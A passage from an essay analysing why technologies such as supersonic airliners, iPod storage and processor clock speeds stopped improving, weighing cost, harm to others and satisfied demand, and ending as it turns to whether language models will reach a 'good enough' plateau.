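with C′(v) now the cost per passenger of a little more speed. Richer passengers would push that speed up, and dearer fuel would push it down.

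This condition can hold because passengers have little use for more speed, or because more speed has become very expensive. In the strict sense, which matches ordinary speech, a product is "good enough" only when demand is satisfied, so that users would turn down better performance even at a modest extra price. Someone who wants a faster flight but can't afford it is not satisfied. Harm to others is a separate obstacle, because a government may forbid an improvement that passengers would gladly pay for.

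### A parable about aeroplanes

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made the airliner case famous in *Web Design* (2014), a talk for designers published on his website, Idle Words. He asks what a Boeing engineer in 1965 would have expected of air travel fifty years later. The engineer had seen airliners get faster all his life, and Boeing was designing one that would fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. The speeds in the table are Cegłowski's. The times are 5,500 km, roughly the distance from London to New York, divided by each speed, so they ignore take-off, landing and fuel stops.

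| Aircraft | Speed (km/h) | Time for 5,500 km | Time saved by each extra 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junkers G-24 (1920s) | 170 | 32.4 hours | |
| DC-3 (1930s) | 333 | 16.5 hours | 9.7 hours |
| Boeing Stratocruiser (1940s) | 480 | 11.5 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Boeing 707 (1950s) | about 1,000 | 5.5 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Boeing 2707 (planned for the 1970s) | 2,900 | 1.9 hours | 11 minutes |

Boeing's best engineers worked on the supersonic 2707. The company saw its new jumbo jet, the 747, as a stopgap that would carry passengers until the 2707 arrived and then become a freighter. The 747's hump makes it easier to load cargo. But Boeing never finished a 2707, and it kept building 747s until 2023. The 787, Boeing's most advanced airliner when Cegłowski spoke, cruises at around 900 km/h, slower than the 707.

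Airlines slow down to save fuel, as the marginal condition predicts. This is good evidence against a technical limit, which would have held speeds steady but not lowered them. Military aircraft had also flown at three times the speed of sound in the 1960s.

Cegłowski gives three causes: faster planes cost more and more to build and run, their noise and exhaust harmed other people, and the existing planes were good enough, since very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. He also predicted a similar levelling-off in computing, and the AI researcher Colin Raffel has since applied the parable to language models. We should ask how much each cause contributed before extending the parable that far.

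### Who believed the forecasts?

Confident forecasts were common. In 1959 a British government committee thought the world might buy 150 to 500 supersonic airliners, and expected technical progress to erode their extra cost. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) predicted a market for 500 by 1990. Najeeb Halaby, who ran the agency in the early 1960s, insisted that supersonic planes were coming "as surely as tomorrow". By October 1969, 26 airlines had reserved delivery positions for 122 Boeing 2707s. Airlines also took out more than 100 options on Concorde, which Britain and France were building together. Only 14 Concordes entered service, all with the British and French state airlines, which got them at a steep discount.

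Some in industry and government doubted the supersonic future, although Cegłowski says everyone believed in it. The airlines' trade association published requirements for a supersonic airliner that were almost impossible to meet, as a warning to its promoters. The manufacturer Douglas told the US Air Force that developing one would take "virtually unlimited resources" and might never pay. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, doubted that the American project could make a profit, and delayed it for years. Boeing paid for the whole development of the 747 but resisted contributing even a quarter of the cost of the 2707, its supersonic airliner.

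Boeing's reluctance is better evidence than the order books, because the company stood to lose its own money, while an option or a delivery position commits an airline to very little. So the failed forecast came mostly from governments and enthusiasts, and many of those who would have had to pay had doubts from the start.

### How much would passengers have paid?

The economist Reuben Gronau (1970), in *Some Applications*, worked out how many travellers would choose a supersonic plane at different fares. He assumed that a traveller compares only time and money. Let P_S and T_S be the fare and travel time of the supersonic plane, and P_A and T_A those of an ordinary jet. The traveller chooses the supersonic plane if an hour is worth more than

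K = (P_S − P_A) / (T_A − T_S)

For a trip of 2,500 miles, for example, Gronau estimated that the ordinary fare would be about $157 and that flying supersonic would save about 3.6 hours. With a 10% surcharge, the supersonic ticket costs $16 more, so K is about $4.40 an hour. Gronau then estimated what air travellers would earn in 1975 and initially assumed that they valued an hour of travel at an hour's pay.

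| Surcharge for the supersonic plane | Value of an hour needed | Share of trips over 700 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about $4.50 | over 80% |
| 20% | about $9 | 35% |
| 50% | about $23 | under 10% |

If travellers valued an hour of their time at only half their hourly pay, the supersonic plane's market share at a 10% surcharge would fall from over 80% to about 35%. If they valued it at twice their hourly pay, as some airlines believed, the plane would keep over 80% of the market even at a 20% surcharge.

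These figures suggest that demand for speed was far from satisfied in 1970. At the same fare, nearly everybody would have taken the faster plane, and most long-distance travellers might have paid a little more. But Gronau gave each traveller a fixed value for every hour saved, so his model could not show people losing interest in speed once flights were short enough. It also left out seat comfort and limits on supersonic flight over land. He called his cases hypothetical, and they are more useful for showing how quickly the market would shrink as the surcharge rose.

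### What speed cost

Concorde's real costs were far beyond the range that Gronau considered. Supersonic flight burns five to seven times as much fuel as subsonic flight. The slim body and swept-back wings that suit supersonic speeds give poor lift at the low speeds of takeoff and landing. Passengers and cargo made up only about 6% of Concorde's weight, compared with 20% for a 747. Concorde could not have crossed the Atlantic with even 2% less range.

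Concorde cost about twice as much as a 747 to buy and to operate, and carried about a quarter as many passengers, so each seat cost several times as much. Pan Am had asked Boeing for a jet that would cut the cost of a seat by 30%, and the 747 lowered the price of crossing the Atlantic. The 1973 oil crisis then raised the price of fuel, which hurt the least fuel-efficient aircraft most.

Low sales made all this worse. Britain and France first expected to spend £150 million to £170 million on development, and spent about five times that. A development cost of £800 million comes to £57 million per aircraft when spread over 14 aircraft, but would have been £4 million over 200. The high price reduced the number of buyers, which raised each aircraft's share of the development cost.

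British Airways eventually made an operating profit on Concorde, excluding the cost of the aircraft, by raising fares and dropping every regular route except London to New York. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn't airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* puts the final fare at about $20,000 in 2016 dollars. If that was a return fare, and a comfortable subsonic seat cost $6,000 (an invented figure), the passenger would have paid $14,000 to save about seven hours, or $2,000 an hour. Some people paid it, but the airline had trouble filling 100 seats even on that one route.

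Better management of Concorde would not have changed the physics of drag. Boom, which wants to sell a new supersonic airliner, has an interest in blaming Concorde's design rather than the idea of supersonic travel. It argues that governments set the requirements to win a Cold War contest and paid little attention to airline economics. This is partly right, since the treaty between Britain and France had no exit clause and the two countries built duplicate production lines. But the Soviet state airline also gave up its country's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, as too expensive to run, even though the planned economy did not depend on ticket sales.

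### Noise as a cost to other people

An aircraft that flies faster than sound produces a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, so it reaches everyone along the route. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to see how people would react. By the end, 27% of residents said they could not accept repeated booms, and people had made 9,594 complaints of damage to buildings.

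A rough calculation shows how large this harm might be relative to the ticket price. The booms over Oklahoma City covered a path up to 16 miles wide. On a 2,000-mile flight, a path of that width would cover 32,000 square miles. At 60 people per square mile, close to the American average at the time, nearly two million people would hear the boom. If each of them would pay one cent to avoid the noise, the total would be about $19,000 per flight, or $77 for each of 250 passengers. By Gronau's estimates, an ordinary ticket for that distance cost $127. Charging passengers for the boom would thus have added about 60% to the fare, more than the surcharge that he expected to leave the supersonic plane with under a tenth of the market.

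The one-cent figure is only a guess, and most people in Oklahoma City said they could live with the booms. But it would be wrong to count only the buyers. In this example, a few hundred people save a couple of hours each, while millions who are not on the plane have to put up with the boom.

Noise also made the 2707 more expensive. Boeing had already abandoned wings that swung back in flight in 1968 because the mechanism was too heavy. Late in 1969 the government told the company to meet a noise standard 12 decibels stricter, which required heavier engines and a heavier wing. The aircraft would have weighed 100,000 pounds more than a 747, carried two-thirds as many passengers and cost twice as much. Boeing said it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production.

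Congress stopped funding the 2707 in 1971, after the government had spent more than $800 million. The FAA did not ban civil supersonic flight over land until 1973, so the ban did not end the project, although it was widely expected and that shrank the projected market. Fear of damage to the ozone layer also turned people against the project. That fear was probably exaggerated, since scientists estimated in 1995 that a fleet of 500 supersonic aircraft would reduce ozone by 1% to 2%.

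### Weighing the three causes

The ban better explains why hardly anyone tried again in the decades after 1973. Dourado and Hammond (2016) argue in *Make America Boom Again* that the technology to fly from New York to Los Angeles in two hours already exists, and that the government should replace the ban with a modest noise standard. The ban closed a very large market. Trips of more than 700 miles made up about two-thirds of American passenger miles in 1964, and most of those would have been over land.

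The ban didn't cover the Atlantic, however, where plenty of wealthy travellers were in a hurry. Even so, in Concorde's early years only the route between London and New York made money. NASA later worked with manufacturers on a 300-seat supersonic airliner for routes over water. One of them, McDonnell Douglas, forecast sales of 500 to 1,500 planes. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a Boeing study then found that such a plane would have to be as quiet and economical as the best subsonic jets. NASA ended the programme in 1999. Since the ban didn't apply to routes over water, cost and airport noise must have been enough to stop the project.

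A subsonic project gives better evidence about whether demand for speed was already satisfied. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, an airliner that would fly at up to 98% of the speed of sound, too slow to cause a sonic boom. It would have taken nearly an hour less than a jet flying at 85% of the speed of sound on a seven-hour route. Airlines told Boeing they would rather have lower operating costs. In December 2002 Boeing dropped the project and turned to the more economical design that became the 787.

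This case is about as close as aviation has come to a good-enough plateau in the strict sense, because neither the ban nor the sonic boom was an obstacle and the extra cost was far smaller than Concorde's. It is not conclusive, though, because air travel had slumped after the September 2001 attacks, and airlines were choosing on behalf of passengers, who never got to compare the two fares.

Cost seems to have been the main reason supersonic flight itself stopped, with noise second. Noise reduced the market, and the effort to control it added weight. Satisfied demand mattered mainly because it limited how much extra passengers would pay. Going from the DC-3 to the 707 saved 11 hours on the table's Atlantic journey, and the 2707 would have saved less than four more. Cegłowski is right that crossing in three hours instead of six was worth little to most travellers, but they turned it down at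 Concorde's prices and were never offered it for $50 more.

### Where the improvement went

Airliners kept improving after their speed levelled off. Larger cabins and more efficient engines reduced the cost of carrying each passenger, and new jets burn roughly half as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as those of the 1960s. Inflation-adjusted fares fell a long way. The risk of death per flight is now a small fraction of what it was in the 1970s. Cegłowski's flight from Switzerland to San Francisco for his talk took eleven hours and cost about $1,000. He found it long and uncomfortable, but good enough.

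So a technology can keep advancing after one measure of its performance has plateaued. The 1965 engineer would have been badly wrong about speed, but might have been pleasantly surprised by how many people could afford to fly. Once extra speed cost more than it was worth, engineering effort did more good elsewhere. Lower subsonic fares also made it harder for any later supersonic plane to compete.

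### The attempt to bring it back

American policy began to change in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the order set a deadline of 3 December 2025, but the agency did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. Under the proposal, an aircraft could fly faster than sound over the United States if the pressure of its boom at ground level did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that the agency also has to write rules for noise at take-off and landing, and hopes to finish both sets by mid-2027. In March 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require similar changes and sent it to the Senate.

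The proposal relies on a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels more slowly in the cold air at cruising height than in the warmer air near the ground, so if an aircraft flies only slightly faster than the local speed of sound, its shock waves bend back upwards before they reach the ground. Mondaq's *Enabling Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) notes that the FAA based its standard largely on collected data and manufacturers' statements.

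This technique gives up much of the speed, because in still air it works only up to roughly 1,200 km/h, about a third faster than today's airliners. On a 4,000 km flight across the United States, that would save a little over an hour. Passengers may well want that hour, but the saving is closer to what the Sonic Cruiser offered than to what the 2707 promised.

NASA is trying to make supersonic flight quiet. Its experimental X-59 has a long nose and a body shaped to keep the shock waves from merging, so people below should hear only a soft thump. The aircraft first flew supersonically on 5 June 2026, according to NASA (2026), and has since reached 1.53 times the speed of sound, according to El Cronista's *NASA's experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound* (2026). Antena 3's *Supersonicul „silențios” al NASA traversează pentru prima dată SUA* (2026) reports that NASA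 still has to measure the noise on the ground and then fly over communities to see how people react. The X-59 will never carry passengers. If people accept the thump, the design would remove much of the harm to others, but it wouldn't reduce the fuel bill.

Boom Supersonic is trying to solve the cost problem. Its planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at 1.7 times the speed of sound, and Boom says fares could be comparable to today's business-class fares. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) reports 130 orders and pre-orders. Boom's small test aircraft flew faster than sound in early 2025, and a few weeks later did so without an audible boom on the ground.

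The engine has been harder. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other large engine makers weren't interested, so Boom decided to build its own. On 21 November 2026 it ran the core of that engine for the first time. Boom plans to use the same core in gas turbines that supply electricity to AI data centres, and hopes this business will help pay for the airliner. But its first turbine customer, which had ordered 29 for $1.25 billion, dropped out in September. Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, has said Overture may arrive a year or two after its 2029 target.

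The order book deserves the same caution as those of the 1960s, when more than 200 reservations and options for two aircraft models led to 14 Concordes in service. The engine makers' refusals resemble Boeing's reluctance to invest in the 2707. These decisions suggest that experienced companies don't expect enough sales to repay the development cost, although the companies could be wrong.

### What a second attempt could show

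Overture would be much more informative than Concorde if its fares were close to business class. It would cover 5,500 km in about 3.1 hours of cruising, compared with 6.1 hours for a plane flying at 900 km/h. If the fares and seats were equally good, a passenger who still chose the slower plane would be turning down a three-hour saving at no extra fare. If Overture's fare were $1,500 higher, its passengers would be valuing each hour saved at $500 or more, and airlines could see how many such people there are.

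Full planes at those prices would suggest that cost and noise had held back an existing market, rather than that supersonic travel disappeared because travellers were satisfied with slower flights. They wouldn't show that a good supersonic airliner would have succeeded in 1971. Incomes have risen since then and far more people fly long distances, so travellers may now value an hour enough to raise the speed they consider good enough.

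Empty seats on a quiet, reliable supersonic aircraft with business-class fares would be the best evidence yet for Cegłowski's explanation. Passengers can now work online during a flight or sleep on a flat bed, so they may mind an hour in the air less than passengers did in 1970. If Boom runs out of money before it delivers an aircraft, that will be further evidence about the cost of development but almost none about demand, because no passenger will have had the choice of flying on one.

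## How often have technology forecasts failed for this reason?

Supersonic travel failed for several reasons, and satisfied demand was probably not the main one. The five cases below also have mixed causes. The first is the only one in which improvement stopped because buyers clearly had enough.

| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music-player storage | Mid-2000s: capacity keeps doubling, which implies 160,000 GB by 2017 | 128 GB in the top iPod of 2017 | Buyers had room for all their music |
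| Disk drives | 1985: few buyers for a smaller drive | The smaller drive took over the market | Larger drives held more than desktop users needed |
| Processor clock speed | 2001: 20 to 30 GHz by 2010 | About 3.5 GHz in fast desktop chips of 2010 | Heat |
| Crewed spaceflight | 1969: a Mars landing is possible within 15 years | Nobody has gone | The government would not pay |
| Airbus A380 | 2000: 1,200 very large airliners in 20 years | 251 A380s | Smaller aircraft were cheaper to run |

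### Music players and disk drives

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a large computing laboratory at MIT in the early 2000s, wanted to show sponsors how fast technology was changing. Brooks (2017) recalls recording how much storage about $400 would buy in each year's new iPod, Apple's portable music player. It was 10 gigabytes in 2003 and doubled every year, reaching 160 in 2007. He extended the trend and asked what people would do with so much memory in their pockets. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPod that year held less than the 2007 model.

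Brooks's explanation is that the 2007 iPod could already hold any reasonable person's music collection. At about 4 megabytes a song, its 160 gigabytes held 40,000 songs, or nearly four months of music played day and night. Apple also switched from small disks to flash memory, which holds less for the money but is faster and harder to break. Idle Words describes the same switch in phones and laptops as a choice to reduce capacity. Buyers could accept the reduction because they had capacity to spare, so this is a good-enough plateau in the strict sense.

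In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the business scholar Clayton Christensen described a similar surplus in computer disk drives. Mainframe buyers wanted about 15% more capacity each year, while manufacturers provided 22% more. If supply and demand start out equal, ten years at those rates leaves buyers with 80% more capacity than they want. Christensen argued that once buyers have enough of one quality, they start to choose by others, such as size, reliability and price.

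Seagate, a leading maker of drives for desktop computers, misjudged this change. In 1985 it showed prototypes of a smaller, 3.5-inch drive to its main customers, who wanted more capacity and weren't interested. So Seagate's managers forecast low sales and shelved the project. Conner Peripherals, a start-up, sold drives of that size to makers of portable computers, and the smaller drives soon held enough for desktop machines too.

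A disk-drive forecast did fail because demand was satisfied, but the forecast was too low, and capacity never levelled off. A desktop drive held tens of megabytes in the mid-1980s, and manufacturers now sell drives of more than 30 terabytes, about a million times as much. Although some customers had enough capacity, others, eventually including data-centre owners, kept paying for more.

### Processor speeds

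A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes each second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. Patrick Gelsinger, a senior engineer at Intel, the largest maker of processors, predicted in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. A year later, he expected 30 GHz in a typical desktop computer and 5 GHz in handheld ones, according to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002).

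He was right about the transistors, since Intel was selling a desktop processor with more than a billion of them by 2010. But clock speeds stalled, and Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* dates this to the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 that Intel introduced in 2004. The fastest desktop chips today reach only about 6 GHz.

The main obstacle was heat. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly

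P = C V² f

where C is the electrical capacitance that it switches, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Doubling the speed at the same voltage doubles the power. A faster clock often needs a higher voltage as well, and if the voltage also doubles, the power rises eightfold. For decades, engineers limited the problem by making transistors smaller and lowering the voltage. By the early 2000s they could not lower it much further, because very small transistors leak current even when they are off.

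Sutter (2004), in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, blames heat, power consumption and leakage for the sharp change in the trend of processor clock speeds around 2003. On the earlier trend, Intel would have had a 10 GHz chip by early 2005. Instead, it gave up its plans for a 4 GHz chip in autumn 2004.

Gelsinger warned in the same paper as his forecast that chips would soon need far too much power if the old trends continued. He recommended putting several processors on one chip, and cited a rule of thumb that doubling a processor's area multiplies its performance by only about 1.4. Two processors in that doubled area can do up to twice the work of the original, if the work can be divided. Chip designers mostly took this approach.

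Cegłowski counts processors among what he calls the victories of good enough, saying that Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor but won't because most people don't need one. His explanation doesn't fit the years when speeds stalled. Sutter, a software expert, observed that programs always used any extra speed, and that programmers had come to rely on each new chip to provide it without extra work on their part. Customers would presumably have welcomed a 10 GHz processor at the usual price, but nobody could cool one cheaply. Cegłowski's explanation fits the following decade better, when people moved to phones with weaker processors and hardly minded.

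### A trip to Mars and a very large airliner

Two months after the first Moon landing, the Space Task Group, a committee led by the US vice president, advised President Nixon on what to do next in space. Its report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years. Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, told the vice president that the date "could be the early 1980s", according to *Humans to Mars*, a history of the agency's plans. Nobody has landed on Mars, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

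The government had in one sense got what it wanted from space. The Space Task Group wrote that the United States had won the race with the Soviets for the time being, and that public frustration over Soviet successes had faded. That frustration had done much to win support for the Moon landing. Cost was also a serious obstacle. NASA's annual spending had already fallen from nearly $6 billion to about $4 billion, and the more ambitious schedule would have returned it to about $6 billion by 1976. Many people wanted to spend the money on health, education or cities instead.

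The buyer's other priorities are therefore a more accurate explanation than existing spacecraft being good enough. The 15-year figure was also a claim about what NASA could do if someone paid, and the group left the date to the president. Nobody paid, so the claim remains untested.

Airbus launched the A380, a double-deck airliner, in 2000. Kingsley-Jones, an aviation consultant, writes that Airbus forecast early on that all manufacturers together would deliver nearly 1,200 very large passenger aircraft. Airbus delivered 251 A380s before it ended production in 2021, and Boeing delivered 36 passenger versions of its last 747 model. The forecast put 4% of demand in the Middle East, but airlines there took half of these aircraft.

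Airbus designed the A380 to be 15% cheaper to operate than the older 747-400, but its real competitors turned out to be large twin-engined aircraft. Boeing had delivered more than 100 of one such model, the 777-300ER, by the time the A380 entered service, two years late. The head of Qantas later said that flying two of Boeing's newer 787s on a route cost less than flying one A380.

Demand for flying had certainly not levelled off. Thomas (2017) reports in *Boeing predicts Airbus will not build all its A380 orders* that Boeing says its 1997 forecast of about 23,000 airliners over 20 years was right about the total but wrong about the mix of sizes. Boeing competes with Airbus, so it had an interest in the comparison, but A380 sales support its point about size. Airlines wanted cheap seats, and a very large aircraft was no longer the cheapest way to provide them.

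### Early forecasts about AI

Some of the best-known failed forecasts are about AI itself. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Writers usually date this forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. Simon had also said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match forty years after that forecast.

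These forecasts failed because the machines could not do the work, so buyers never had the chance to decide that a moderately intelligent computer was good enough. Funding fell largely because results were poor. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. A graph of spending might level off as it would at a good-enough plateau, even though customers were far from satisfied.

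When the AI industry recovered in the 1980s, it sold narrow systems. One program, R1, chose the parts for each customer's computer order and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. According to the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, the field had turned from general problem-solving to expert programs partly because general systems were so hard to build. R1's success is therefore weak evidence of what buyers would have chosen if both kinds had worked.

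Muehlhauser also found that people were less optimistic than the famous quotations suggest. Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, even if machines could technically do them. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

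### Forecasts of a plateau that failed

Forecasters have also expected progress to stop when it didn't. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. In a transcript from Intel (2007), Gelsinger reminds Moore on stage that he had predicted the law's end many years earlier, and Moore agrees.

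Manufacturers use light to print circuits on chips. Experts repeatedly predicted the smallest feature that light could print, and manufacturers then printed smaller ones. The economist Rebecca Henderson found in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1995) that these supposedly natural limits depended on assumptions about lenses and other equipment, and the equipment kept improving.

Brooks wrote in 2017 that Moore's law was ending because engineers had reached a physical limit. He was partly right, because progress had slowed but not stopped. The main data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2016 had about 15 billion transistors, and its 2024 successor joined two pieces of silicon with 104 billion each. The number of transistors on a single piece therefore doubled about every three years, more slowly than under Moore's law.

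Official projections of solar power were wrong in a similar way. During the 2010s, the International Energy Agency's main scenario repeatedly showed yearly installations staying fairly flat. Actual installations rose from roughly 50 gigawatts in 2015 to about 600 in 2024. The agency says its scenarios show the results of particular policies and are not forecasts, which is a fair defence, though many people used them as forecasts.

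Projections of solar costs were also far too cautious. Rupert Way and colleagues, in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), collected 2,905 projections of how fast costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over ten years, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

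Cegłowski's own 2014 forecast belongs on this list too. He said the industry was turning away from very high performance because most people didn't need it. Nvidia's data-centre business had revenue of $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, up 110% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The same business brought in about $0.3 billion in the whole financial year that covered most of 2014.

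He may still have been right about most people, since few of them buy such chips for home use. The chip industry clearly did not turn away from higher performance, but these sales don't prove that final customers will pay for all of it. More than half of the data-centre revenue came from the companies that run the largest data centres, and they are buying partly to meet demand they expect later.

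Some of these failures count more than others against the idea of a good-enough plateau. Only Cegłowski predicted that users would have enough. Most predictions of the end of Moore's law concerned physical limits, and the solar projections were mainly wrong about costs and policy.

### How a new use restarts demand

Demand for a product often comes from several uses, each of which may need a different level of performance. The condition for a plateau, that marginal value equals marginal cost, then becomes

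V₁′(q) + V₂′(q) + … = C′(q)

The left side adds up what a little more performance is worth in each use. If every existing use has enough performance, each term is close to zero. A new use adds a term, and if that term is large, improvement becomes worthwhile again.

Portable storage shows how this happens. High-resolution phone video takes roughly 170 megabytes a minute, while music takes about one. The 160 gigabytes needed for 40,000 songs would hold less than 16 hours of that video. The top iPhone had 256 gigabytes in 2017, and by 2025 one was available with two terabytes, about eight times as much. That is still far below the line Brooks drew for his sponsors, but storage started growing again once people filled their phones with photographs and video.

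Computer chips followed a similar course. Most office workers had enough speed by 2014, but gamers kept paying for better graphics chips. In 2012, researchers used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images far better than its rivals. Cegłowski could have known about AlexNet when he gave his talk, but few people then expected neural networks to create such a large market for chips.

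A new use may need a level of performance that didn't exist before, so earlier surveys of demand can't include its customers. Predicting a lasting plateau just because present users are satisfied is therefore risky. The risk is greatest for inputs with many possible uses, such as computing power, storage and electricity. Faster airliners have fewer possible uses, and no important new one has appeared since the 1960s.

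### Scoring past forecasts

A list of anecdotes can't show how often forecasts fail, but several people have scored larger sets.

- In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright asked a panel to judge the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely. About 80% of those on computers and communications succeeded, which Albright linked to long, steady trends in the underlying technology.
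- Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reviewed more than 400 predictions by three science fiction writers in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022). Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right a little under half the time, and Robert Heinlein about a third of the time, leaving out unclear cases.
- Dan Luu, a software engineer, got much worse results in *Futurist Prediction Methods and Accuracy* (2022). Most of the well-known futurists he graded were right no more than about one time in ten. He gave Ray Kurzweil, who is famous for extending exponential trends, 7%.

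Luu objected that the grading behind Karnofsky's review was too generous to vague predictions and to those that needed little foresight, which anyone can make to raise their hit rate. The studies also cover different people and use different standards, so their results shouldn't be averaged. Luu thought that the better forecasters tended to know their subjects in detail, while the others often applied one big idea to everything.

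Statistical tests avoid some of these problems because they use numbers instead of judgements about wording. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), studied the costs of 53 technologies. In their simplest model, the logarithm of cost, y, changes each year by a steady amount μ plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

A forecaster estimates μ from the past m years and extends it τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation σ, the variance of the forecast error is

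σ² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from the forecaster's imperfect estimate of the trend. Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making thousands of forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at each date. Once they allowed for shocks whose effects carry over from one year to the next, the errors grew with time much as the model predicted.

Suppose the logarithm of a technology's cost has fallen by 0.1 a year for ten years, with σ equal to 0.15. The best forecast for the cost in another ten years is 37% of today's. But the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm is 0.67, so there is only about a two-in-three chance that the cost will be between 19% and 72% of today's. There is also about a 7% chance that it won't fall at all, even though the model includes no physical limit and no point at which buyers are satisfied, so a decade without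 progress may be bad luck.

None of these studies counts how many forecasts failed because existing performance was already good enough for buyers. Farmer and Lafond's sample is particularly unsuitable for such a count because they kept only technologies that had clearly improved. They also tracked costs, which can keep falling after another kind of performance stops rising, as happened with airliners.

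### Why famous failures give no base rate

Writers repeat the stories of Concorde and the flying car more often than forecasts that came true, because they make better stories. Forecasts that were too low also get less attention. In FlightGlobal, the head of Airbus recalls that the company launched its small A320 with a business case that assumed about 700 aircraft in total. Thirty years later it was building 700 a year, but far more people have heard about the A380's poor sales.

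Suppose forecasters make 1,000 predictions of continued improvement and 500 fail, 50 of them because existing products are already good enough for buyers. Then 5% of the forecasts fail for this reason. A writer could still pick five striking examples from those 50 and make the problem look universal. The table at the start of this section has the same weakness, since most of its cases were chosen because they went wrong.

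A proper count would start with a complete list of forecasts, drawn up before the outcomes were known. Judges would then decide why each failure happened, which can be hard even with good records, as Concorde shows. Until someone does this, the examples can establish that good-enough plateaus occur, but not how often.

### Why a ceiling is hard to estimate

Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off. A common formula for it is

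q(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time when performance reaches half the ceiling. At any point, performance is growing at the rate r(1 − q/K). When it has reached 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than at the start, which is far too small a change to notice in most data.

In the table, both technologies roughly double in performance every year at first. One has a ceiling of 1,000, and the other has a ceiling of 2,000 and reaches its midpoint a year later.

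| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 2,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.8 | 7.8 | under 1% |
| 5 | 30 | 31 | 2% |
| 7 | 111 | 118 | 6% |
| 8 | 200 | 222 | 11% |
| 10 | 500 | 667 | 33% |
| 15 | 970 | 1,882 | 94% |

If measurements are accurate only to within 10%, a forecaster can hardly tell the two technologies apart before year 8, when the first is only two years from its midpoint. Five years of perfect data would still be consistent with a ceiling of 1,000, 2,000 or a million.

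A limit that comes from demand can give even less warning. The iPod's capacity doubled every year until 2007 with no sign of slowing, and then stopped. If most customers need about the same amount of storage, they can all have enough at about the same time. Brooks would have learned more by pursuing his question about what people would do with the extra memory than by fitting any curve to his five data points.

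Even a visible slowdown can mislead forecasters. Gelsinger notes that processor clock speeds flattened in the mid-1980s, then started rising quickly again after manufacturers switched to a different type of transistor. In 1989, Intel predicted that the processor of 2000 would run at more than 250 megahertz, which Gelsinger says some people may have thought too bold. Intel's fastest new chip at the end of 2000 ran at 1,500 megahertz.

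## Is AI reaching the point where more capability is not worth its price?

Demand can limit progress without any slowdown beforehand, so extrapolating test scores won't show whether AI is close to such a limit. It is more useful to ask what extra capability costs, who pays for it and what they use it for. Raffel (2026), the AI researcher who applied Cegłowski's airliner parable to language models, starts with cost in *When will language models be good enough?* and asks whether users will one day decide that further improvement, like supersonic flight, isn't worth the price.

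### Raffel's case for a plateau

Developers have improved language models largely by scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. To keep the models improving at a steady pace, they have to multiply their spending. Raffel cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a frontier model rises about fivefold a year, and leaked financial documents suggesting that OpenAI's training costs are roughly $10 billion. At that rate, a $10 billion budget would reach $50 billion after one year and $250 billion after two.

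Meanwhile, matching an older model keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. That is three halvings in two years, so at constant computing prices, a developer could then match the original $10 billion model for $1.25 billion. Training the newest model would cost 200 times that, and customers would have to value its better performance enough to cover the extra cost.

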